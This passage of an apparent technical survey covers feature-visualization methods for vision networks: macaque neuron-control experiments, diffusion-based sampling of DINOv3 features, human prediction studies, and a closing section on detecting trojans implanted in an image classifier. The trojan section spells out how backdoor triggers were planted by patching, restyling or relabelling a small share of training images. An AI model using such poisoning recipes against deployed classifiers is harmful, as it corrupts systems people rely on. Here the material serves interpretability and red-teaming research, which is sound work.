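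The team then accentuated ten photographs for each of the five most reliable recording sites. For every photograph, they made 11 versions intended to produce steadily increasing responses, from weaker than the original's to stronger, and showed them to the monkey the next day. The correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images emphasized the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

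The team also made images on which the two models disagreed as much as possible. Wang (2025) reported in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that these images reduced the neurons' responses when the ordinary network predicted a high response and the robust network a low one, and increased them when the predictions were reversed.

These experiments test the encoding model and the accentuation method together. If an image fails to control a neuron, the method may still have correctly shown what the ordinary network responds to, and the neuron may respond to different things. The difference between the two ResNets supports this reading, since the method was the same for both. Ordinary networks are also more vulnerable to adversarial changes. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), an imperceptible change to a photograph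 greatly shifted the response predicted by an encoding model based on a CLIP ResNet-50.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment that included transformers. The recordings came from the inferotemporal cortex and two earlier visual areas in five macaques. The encoding models used ten networks, among them ordinary and adversarially trained ViTs. Most predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but their accentuated images differed substantially. Images from the adversarially trained ResNets and ViTs controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These images showed more shape and less texture than those from the other networks.

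Feature accentuation can therefore use a ViT to produce images with predictable effects on a brain, at least when the ViT is adversarially trained. That training changes the network, so the result is of limited help in explaining an ordinary ViT already in use. The abstract includes no path similarity or human test results for the ViT images, and both would be needed to compare them with the results on InceptionV1.

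## Sampling images from a diffusion model: features of DINOv3

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to keep images close to photographs in general, whereas feature accentuation keeps an image close to one photograph. The goal is a distribution of natural-looking images in which a feature is more active than usual, rather than the single best image that activation maximization searches for. A viewer looks at several random samples and looks for what they have in common.

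### The most probable image is not a typical one

Maximizing f(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the most probable image under the distribution

π(x) ∝ exp(f(x) − λR(x)).

The penalty R therefore acts as a prior. A penalty on roughness, for example, gives smooth images a higher probability than rough ones. But in high dimensions, the most probable point can be very different from typical samples. Zhou and colleagues call this typical-set mismatch.

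A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density is highest where every value is zero. The squared distance from there is a sum of 150,528 squares, each of which averages 1, so a typical sample lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 away. Almost every sample falls between 385 and 391. The chance of a sample falling within half the typical distance is below e^(−21,168), by a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove. If zero stands for mid-grey, the image with the highest density is plain grey, but the samples look like television static.

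Something similar happens with models of real images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched diffusion models for images with higher likelihood than ordinary samples. They often got cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even when the training data contained no such images.

This is a good reason to distrust a single best image, but it doesn't prove that existing optimized images are atypical for the same reason. Optimizers usually stop at a local maximum, which may be far from the most probable image. Zhou and colleagues consider imperfect optimizers, but only ones that end up near the global maximum, and they don't measure whether real runs end up there.

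### Tilting the distribution of photographs

Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. Zhou and colleagues look for the distribution q that stays closest to p while its average activation reaches a target m:

minimize KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If m is above the average activation on ordinary photographs, the solution is the "tilted" distribution

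q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put this formula into the definition of the divergence. For any distribution q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s(x)] − log Z(β).

We choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. For every q that meets the target, the last two terms add up to at least βm − log Z(β). The first term is never negative and is zero only if q is q_β, so every other q that meets the target has a larger total.

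The number β sets how strongly activation counts. Suppose 90% of photographs lack a feature, 9% show it weakly and 1% show it strongly.

| Photographs | Activation | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Weak | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Strong | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% |
| Average activation | | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 |

Tilting doesn't change the relative frequencies of different photographs within each row. If half of the strongly activating photographs show tennis courts before tilting, half still do afterwards. As β grows without limit, only the most activating images have any probability, and the method reduces to activation maximization.

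Collecting top photographs instead means keeping all those above an activation threshold. At the same average activation, the tilted distribution q_β is always at least as close to p as the thresholded one, because q_β is defined as the closest distribution to p that meets the target. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a target of 6, the total variation distance from p (which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.31 for the tilted distribution and 0.42 for the thresholded one. Being closer to p helps a viewer only if it makes images easier to understand, which Zhou and colleagues assume.

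### One guided denoising step

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to stand in for p. During training, a program mixes each photograph x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε,

where ᾱᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number i rises. The model learns u(xᵢ), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. The method, energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling (EnergyDPS), does four things at each step.

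1. It estimates the finished picture, x̂₀ = (xᵢ + (1 − ᾱᵢ) u(xᵢ)) / √ᾱᵢ. If ᾱᵢ is 0.25, a noisy pixel is 0.70 and u there is −0.58, the estimate for that pixel is (0.70 − 0.75 × 0.58) / 0.5 = 0.53.
2. It takes an ordinary denoising step, which blends the noisy image with the estimate and adds a little fresh noise. Call the result x′.
3. It runs the estimate x̂₀ through the network under study, reads off s(x̂₀), and computes the gradient with respect to the noisy image xᵢ. This means backpropagating through the diffusion model as well.
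4. It moves the result in that direction: xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢ β ∇s(x̂₀), where ζᵢ is a step size.

The network under study receives an estimate of a clean picture rather than the noisy image. The procedure adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which reconstructs an image from an incomplete or noisy measurement. In the form given in *HarmoCore* (2026), DPS adjusts the image to reduce the squared difference between the real measurement and the one that x̂₀ would produce. EnergyDPS replaces that difference with the feature's activation.

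The fourth step is an approximation. The exact correction is the gradient of log E[exp(βs(x₀)) | xᵢ], which averages over all the clean pictures the noisy image could become. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of one averaged picture. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact correction would give the tilted distribution, but computing it would require training a separate network for every feature and every β.

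It is unclear how much the approximation matters. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) describes the errors from such shortcuts as irreducible. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that DPS comes closer to maximizing a posterior than to sampling from it. If that also holds for EnergyDPS, its images may have some of the mismatch the method was meant to avoid. In a two-dimensional toy problem, EnergyDPS stayed closer to p than retrieval or penalized optimization at every activation level, but typical-set mismatch becomes severe only in high dimensions.

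The program also turns off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a cap c, which has the same effect as replacing s(x) with min(s(x), c). With strong guidance, nearly all the probability then goes to images that reach the cap, in proportion to their probability under p. This is close to the hard threshold that Zhou and colleagues criticize.

### The comparison on 100 features

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a network they call "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large". They almost certainly meant ConvNeXt Large, because the smaller models described in *DINOv3* (2025) are all ViTs or ConvNeXts. The DINOv3 ConvNeXts learned from a ViT with 7 billion parameters (*Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection*, 2026), but they are convolutional, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about transformers.

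The features come from a transcoder, which here is an SAE whose encoder also takes neighbouring positions as input. It keeps up to 64 active features at each point of a 16 by 16 grid. The score s(x) is 0.3 times a feature's highest value on the grid plus 0.7 times its average. Zhou and colleagues report that this mixture gave fewer repetitive textures than the highest value alone, which is a little surprising because rewarding the average usually encourages repetition.

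They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer. DiffExplainer, introduced in *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024), optimizes the prompt of a text-to-image model. The MACO baseline apparently lacked MACO's fixed spectrum. On 100 randomly chosen, strongly activating features, they matched each method's activations to those of the top photographs. The average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, so weaker activations do not explain EnergyDPS's gain in realism.

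Four people and two AI models then rated the images without knowing which method made them. They saw four images at a time, described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
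| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Human average, as published | 2.92 | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| Average of all four people | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The published human averages match the averages for only the first three people. With the fourth included, EnergyDPS still ranks first, but MACO ranks ahead of DiffExplainer.

All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, but the size of its lead over MACO depends heavily on Person 3, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score on average. Without Person 3, the human averages are 2.65 for EnergyDPS and 2.35 for MACO. The preference for EnergyDPS therefore seems fairly reliable, but the full-point gap between the published averages does not.

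Nobody rated the top photographs, so the study doesn't show whether generated images are clearer than real ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that finding photographs is slow, taking 4,252 seconds per feature compared with 96 for EnergyDPS and 48 for MACO. But a single pass through ImageNet could record the top photographs for every feature at once, so the time per feature would be small.

EnergyDPS also scored highest on two automatic measures of picture quality. Its QualiCLIP score was 0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. Its NRQM score was 6.78, well above MACO's 4.49 but barely above DiffExplainer's 6.75. The QualiCLIP advantage over MACO was largest in an early layer and almost disappeared in a later one (0.428 against 0.427). Neither measure takes the feature into account.

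The work on SAE features in ViTs left open how much of the improvement comes from the SAE and how much from the optimizer. A pilot by Zhou and colleagues helps answer this. They used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random transcoder features. GPT-5.4 gave the neurons an average score of 2.24 and the features 2.90, and 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features scored above 2.5. The choice of target therefore made a large difference even with the same sampler. The pilot used one AI rater and a convolutional network, so it would be worth repeating on a ViT with human raters.

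### What a text prompt can leave out

DiffExplainer also produces a distribution of images. It feeds a text-to-image diffusion model a prompt that contains a few trainable vectors, called soft tokens, and solves

maximize the average of s(G(z, t)) over random starting noise z,

where t is the prompt and G(z, t) the generated picture. New noise at every step prevents the prompt from working for only one picture. To keep backpropagation affordable, Pennisi and colleagues use a fast version of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

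DiffExplainer uses a text-to-image model because a GAN trained on ImageNet tends to generate whatever its training data contained. For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, an old convolutional network, a GAN-based method generated bees, while DiffExplainer generated flowers, which suggests that CaffeNet relies partly on flowers to recognize bees. In a study, 100 graduate students rated DiffExplainer's images as more similar to the relevant parts of real photographs than images from an older optimization method (3.08 against 2.40 out of 5). However, DiffExplainer's results depend on the starting seed, and some runs produce unclear images.

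Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts work for class logits but lose information about inner features. "Bee" and "flower" are easy to express in words, while an inner feature may respond to a particular mesh or curve that captions rarely mention. Formally, a prompt can select only from the distributions that the text-to-image model offers. For any such distribution q that reaches the target activation,

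KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β).

This follows from the identity used to derive the tilt. If no prompt produces a distribution close to q_β, the last term is large and the images move further from p than necessary.

The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, so it can't show how restrictive prompts are in practice. Soft tokens don't have to correspond to words and can express more than a caption can. DEXTER, a related method limited to real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature, while the others reached about 15. *DiG-IN* also found text guidance too imprecise for such tasks. It optimizes the starting noise and a separate conditioning vector for each denoising step, which gives the optimizer much more freedom than one prompt.

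The main evidence against DiffExplainer is visual. For many features, its images showed something quite different from the top photographs, while those from EnergyDPS and MACO were closer. Yet DiffExplainer's images activated the features almost as strongly. They are therefore faithful in the narrow sense that Zhou and colleagues define, and may reveal inputs that the top photographs miss, but they don't represent the photographs that usually activate the feature.

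### How much of the picture comes from the diffusion model?

The same freedom causes trouble for EnergyDPS. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second objective that rewarded images CLIP matched to a caption about a great white shark. Across four images, CLIP's score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They conclude that an outside objective can take over a visualization. The experiment also shows that a high activation leaves much of the picture undetermined. In ordinary EnergyDPS, the diffusion model determines the rest, and a viewer may mistake its contribution for part of the feature.

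Zhou and colleagues reply that natural images are the right reference because DINOv3 is a model of natural images and people can inspect such images directly. They add that realism is different from interpretability, and that the reference should be whatever form of the data people can understand with the least loss.

They also tested how much the diffusion model matters. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, they measured the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which, like FID, compares sets of images. The KID between two sets of unguided samples was 0.32. Guiding the samples to average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 raised their KID from the unguided set to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. Guiding with the feature clearly changes what the diffusion model generates, but the test doesn't show which parts of the new images are needed to activate the feature.

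In another test, they replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM hardly changed. They accept that the choice of diffusion model affects the images and that one trained on a narrow dataset can distort them. Testing whether viewers named the same concept with both models would have been more informative. If hearts also appeared in the face model's images, they would be much more likely to come from the feature. Starting guided and unguided runs from the same noise would also help, because anything that appeared in both could arise without the feature.

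Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the significant limitation that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". The method could therefore produce a clean, convincing but wrong picture of a feature that responds to compression artefacts or adversarial texture. MACO's fixed spectrum has the same weakness, but a diffusion model constrains shapes and objects as well as frequencies.

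### When the diffusion model is the network under study

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualizes the internal features of a diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. It compares single channels of one attention layer with features from an SAE trained on the same layer.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimize the latent directly. This is about ten times faster than optimizing pixels and avoids the checkerboard patterns that can appear when gradients pass through the extra convolutions. They also add penalties to keep the latent's values in the range the decoder can handle.

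A feature may also do different things early and late in denoising. The program therefore finds up to three time-steps at which the feature is most often among the layer's strongest, and makes a separate image for each. At a chosen step t, it can mix fresh noise into the latent z before every forward pass,

z_noise = √ᾱₜ z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε,

so that the network receives the amount of noise it expects at that step. In practice this improved some images and made others worse.

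The starting point mattered more. Every test run that started from random noise collapsed into high-frequency noise. The program therefore starts from a picture it generates while artificially strengthening the feature. This introduces a learned prior, but the prior comes from the network under study. The optimization then takes 100 steps and about a minute.

Single channels mostly gave confusing images. One channel's images mixed fur, eyes, paws and feathers, and its top dataset images showed various animals. Several SAE features gave clearer results, such as human figures, roses and cables. One SAE feature consistently produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its top dataset images shared only this diagonal arrangement, with no common object or texture, and a viewer could easily have missed the pattern without the optimized images.

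Szokalski and Modrzejewski call the unclear channel images adversarial, partly because their activations were far above normal. The animal channel, for example, reached 14.3, when it normally stays between 3 and 5. But the diagonal feature's images were clear even though its activation reached 10.6, about three times its normal maximum of 3 to 4. An unusually high activation therefore doesn't by itself make an image unclear.

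Szokalski and Modrzejewski made all of these judgements themselves. They argue that no accepted measure of human interpretability exists, and they leave a quantitative study to future work. They tuned the settings by eye on small samples from the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features, and ended up with different penalties for the two groups. For each feature, they kept the better of the results with and without added noise. The image for one SAE feature looked like a muddy crowd until they used stronger random transformations, which produced cables that matched the feature's dataset images. They think the optimizer had escaped a poor local maximum. They may be right, but a match with dataset images is weaker evidence that the method succeeded when researchers also use those images to judge which settings work. A blind test in which people match optimized images to dataset images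 for the same feature would give a quantitative result without requiring a general measure of interpretability.

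## Human studies of whether the images help people predict a model

A viewer can find an image clear and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. Ratings of clarity, like those for the DINOv3 images, don't measure this, so researchers have also tested whether people who have seen the images can predict how a unit responds to new pictures.

### Choosing between two photographs

The standard test comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images are either photographs or optimized images made with the 2017 recipe. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and the participant picks the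 one that activates the channel more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, which the team had intended as a simple baseline, and 82% of the time with optimized images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, people were right 73% of the time for photographs and 65% for optimized images. With the full display of 18 images, they were right 91% and 72% of the time. In the first experiment, people were right 82% of the time with the same display of optimized images, so these small groups give only a rough estimate of the gap between photographs and optimized images.

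People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who didn't. Participants scored slightly higher on channels that Olah and colleagues had presented as particularly easy to interpret than on random channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even on the channels chosen as easy to interpret, photographs led to higher scores than feature visualizations.

### Hiding part of the photograph

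The two-choice test can overstate how well photographs help people understand a channel. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' ears, 90% of its top photographs also show grass, and none of its bottom ones do. A person who looks only for grass will be right whenever grass is present and half the time when it isn't, and so will score 95% without understanding what the channel responds to.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version of the task in which this shortcut helps little. Both choices are copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square is placed where it lowers the channel's activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participant has to pick the copy that still activates the channel more, so it helps to know which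 part of the photograph affects the activation.

The team tested five groups of 50 crowd workers on InceptionV1, and each person answered 18 questions. The group that saw optimized images answered 68% correctly. Three other groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They scored 66% to 67%. The group without reference images scored 60%, and it was the only one that differed significantly from the others. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

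Some simple rules did nearly as well without any knowledge of the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose hidden region had less contrast.

The photographs lost their lead in this version, which suggests that part of that lead came from shortcuts like the grass. But the optimized images had no clear advantage either, as they should have if they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, as Olah and colleagues argued. The test could miss a more precise understanding, because a large square can't hide a dog's ear without hiding some of the head.

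### MACO and the Fourier baseline on newer networks

Fel and colleagues used the occlusion test to compare MACO with the Fourier baseline on class logits from VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Each of the 174 participants answered questions about all three networks but was in only one condition: baseline images, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no explanation.

Both MACO groups were significantly more accurate than the baseline group. The baseline group did not differ significantly from the people who saw nothing, and the mask made no significant difference. The ViT was significantly harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

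This is the best evidence that MACO's images are useful as well as more realistic. It doesn't show that they are as useful as photographs, because no group saw photographs. Class logits are also easy to predict. A person who recognizes a llama in the optimized image only has to choose the copy in which the llama is still visible, and might do just as well after reading the word "llama". A group that saw only class names would have shown how much the images help beyond the name.

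The result for the ViT is hard to interpret because it averages over all the groups, including people who saw no images. Poor visualizations may partly explain the result, but the ViT's logits may also depend less on the parts of a photograph that people consider important, which would make the model harder to predict with any kind of explanation.

In the VITAL study's prediction test on ResNet50, the baseline used the same crops and noise as MACO, and MACO scored only two or three points higher. The size of MACO's advantage therefore seems to depend on how the baseline is run.

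### Nine models, with photographs and with optimized images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the original two-choice test to find out whether larger models or more training data make units easier to understand. They tested GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, three versions of ResNet-50 (ordinary, trained to resist adversarial examples, and trained as part of CLIP) and two of ViT-B (ordinary and CLIP).

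For each model, the team chose 84 inner units at random. They recruited 63 crowd workers for each combination of model and image type, and each worker answered 40 questions. In total they collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time on all nine models. They were no more accurate on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, even though ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters. They were somewhat less accurate on the ConvNeXt and the ViTs, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference to average accuracy.

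People did worse with optimized images than with photographs on every model tested. Their scores with optimized images tended to be lower for models that classify ImageNet more accurately, a pattern that did not appear with photographs. They scored significantly higher on the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on any other model except GoogLeNet, which fits the idea that such networks have fewer adversarial patterns for an optimizer to find. Photographs were still far more helpful for that ResNet-50.

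For almost all models, people who felt sure of an answer based on photographs were more likely to be right, but with optimized images this was true for at most two models.

The comparison with optimized images left out both ViTs. The standard procedure gave incoherent images on them, and the team decided against the method of Ghiasi and colleagues because it adds strong noise, which they considered equivalent to a random search for images that activate the unit. That seems too harsh, since Ghiasi and colleagues average gradients over noisy copies, and the gradients still determine how the image changes. But the team also found that the images became unintelligible when they removed or weakened the noise, so the readable results depend heavily on it.

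Each optimized image for the convolutional networks had to activate its unit at least as strongly as any ImageNet photograph did. Within that limit, the program rewarded differences between the images for a unit. This condition makes the networks easier to compare, and it also means that people saw only images at or beyond the top of each unit's natural range.

### A score that replaces the participants

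Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimated that using people to test every unit in hundreds of models would cost more than a billion dollars. They replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the estimated chance of a right answer is

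p = σ( [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) ] / 0.16 ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.4, and p is 0.92. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. (The published formula multiplies by 0.16. With cosine similarities, no score could then exceed 0.66, but the paper reports scores of up to 0.99, which fit division.)

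The scores agree closely with the human results from 2023. The correlation across individual units was 0.80, and noise in the human answers limits the expected maximum to about 0.82. The team then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In a new test with 236 people, the units with high scores were much easier.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as references. Model averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower (correlation between −0.5 and −0.6). Wider layers tended to have units that were easier to read, as expected if superposition makes units hard to read, though wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

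The results for transformers call for some caution. The paper says that its ViT units come from the linear layers in each attention head and that the 2023 study made the same choice, but that study used feed-forward neurons. If the units did come from those attention layers, the ViTs may have scored lower because keys, queries and values are poor targets.

The team also scored SAE features in two convolutional networks. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, the features did not score clearly higher. In a ResNet50 layer, the average rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for an SAE with ten times as many features.

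None of these large comparisons used optimized images. When the team tested the score on such images, it correlated at 0.95 with the human results across the models from 2023. Ranking hundreds of models by how helpful their optimized images are would therefore be feasible, but slower, because each unit needs its own optimization.

### What a high score can hide

The usual test uses two new photographs from opposite ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried less extreme photographs on the ordinary and CLIP versions of ResNet-50, while keeping the reference images the same. When the more activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with optimized images. Even a photograph at that percentile activates the unit unusually strongly, so people had learned very little from the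 reference images about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

A possible defence is that the references were no longer relevant because the unit responds to different things at different activation levels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel think this unlikely because the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the high end. But two kinds of pictures can produce overlapping activations that add up to one hump. Units can respond to different things at different levels, as the ResNet-50 channel for snow and dog-like animals does. In any case, someone who wants to predict the unit's activation needs to know about both kinds of pictures.

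People can also pass the test by elimination. If one of the new photographs resembles the weakly activating references, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

Because DreamSim predicts human scores about as well as possible given the noise, much of the task may be matching pictures that look alike. Photographs have an advantage in this because the new pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, and that the test measures this. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose. But the test doesn't measure whether an optimized image reveals a response to something missing from the photographs.

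The automated score also shows that a unit can be easy to interpret without being important. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored a ResNet-50 throughout its training. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. The team suspects it fell because simple detectors for colours and shapes gave way to more complex ones, which would mean that a model's score can drop as it learns more.

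### Tests on transformers from 2025 and 2026

Recent human studies of transformers have mostly looked at SAE features. The blind ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measured whether people found a feature interpretable, but not whether they could predict it.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a small study in which 21 participants saw five photographs that strongly activated an SAE feature, with the activation marked on each patch, and worked out what the feature responded to. They then predicted whether its activation in other images would be low, medium or high. This covers more of the feature's range than a choice between two extremes, but participants took 25 minutes on average to do two features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. The study did not use optimized images.

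*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) covers supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. Participants either click where they expect an SAE feature to appear in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. Neither task offers a pair of answers, so participants can't rely on elimination. But they see an optimized image, top-activating photographs and heat maps together, so we can't tell from their answers how much the optimized image contributed.

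No published study seems to have tested photographs and optimized images separately on the inner units of a transformer. The two-choice test could do this for feed-forward neurons or SAE features, with optimized images from MACO. The occlusion version, or new photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, would reduce the advantage that the original test gives to photographs.

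## Finding implanted trojans and real flaws in image classifiers

One reason to look inside a classifier is to find mistakes that its test set doesn't reveal. The human studies described so far tested this only indirectly, by asking people to predict how a unit responds to new photographs. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it more directly. They planted 12 faults in a classifier, made images with several tools, and measured how often people could tell from the images what triggers each fault.

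A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a specific wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in the picture. Like an unknown bug, it stays hidden on any test set that lacks the trigger. But researchers know the trigger for a trojan they implanted, so they can check people's answers against it.

### Twelve trojans in a ResNet-50

Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 for two more passes through its training set, after altering or relabelling a few of the images.

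| Trigger | Type | Photographs it works on | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
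| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture at a random place in 1 of every 3,000 training images. For a style trojan, they used a program to redraw the whole photograph in the texture of the trigger, also for 1 image in 3,000. For a natural-feature trojan, they changed only the labels, for about 1 image in 1,500. For example, they found photographs that already contained a fork and changed their labels to "cicada". The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

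The fork trojan required relabelling roughly 850 of ImageNet's approximately 1.28 million training photographs as "cicada", a class with at most 1,300 genuine examples. Anyone with the altered training set could have spotted the forks by browsing that class. The test is therefore about people who have the network but not its training data, such as someone who downloads a model.

The team first tried 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, but most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking the trigger. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, consistently beat the edge detector.

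### Looking for the fork

The remaining tools visualize the trigger without using any image that contains it. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten with the best loss.

The most familiar approach is to maximize the "cicada" logit. The team did this with the Fourier baseline and a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. With a CPPN, the optimizer adjusts its weights instead of the image's frequencies, which favours smooth shapes.

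They also visualized units from the layer just before the classifier. To pick them, they doubled each unit's activation on ordinary validation photographs and took the ten that raised the "cicada" logit most on average.

TABOR, a tool from security research, looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn ordinary photographs x into cicadas:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p.

Penalties keep the mask small. TABOR's inventors had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels and had difficulty with larger ones.

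An adversarial patch is a small square whose pixels the optimizer adjusts until pasting it anywhere in any photograph produces the answer "cicada". Robust feature-level adversaries have the same goal, but BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, draws the patch:

minimize the average of L(f(x ⊕ τ(G(z))), "cicada") over photographs x and random transformations τ.

Here L is the classification error, G is the generator, z is the generator's internal activations, and ⊕ means pasting at a random position. The existing version of this method adjusts z and produces one patch per run. Casper and colleagues added a version that adjusts the generator's weights instead, so one run produces many different patches.

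### What 1,000 people recognized

The team surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine tools, including SNAFUE, a natural-image search method that the team also developed. For each trojan, participants picked which of eight options the images resembled, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published results by type of trojan.

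| Tool | Fork | All natural features | Patches | Styles | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, inner units | 6% | 7% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Fourier, logit | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| TABOR | 1% | 9% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| CPPN, inner units | 39% | 33% | 29% | 10% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 90% | 25% | 48% | 18% | 30% |
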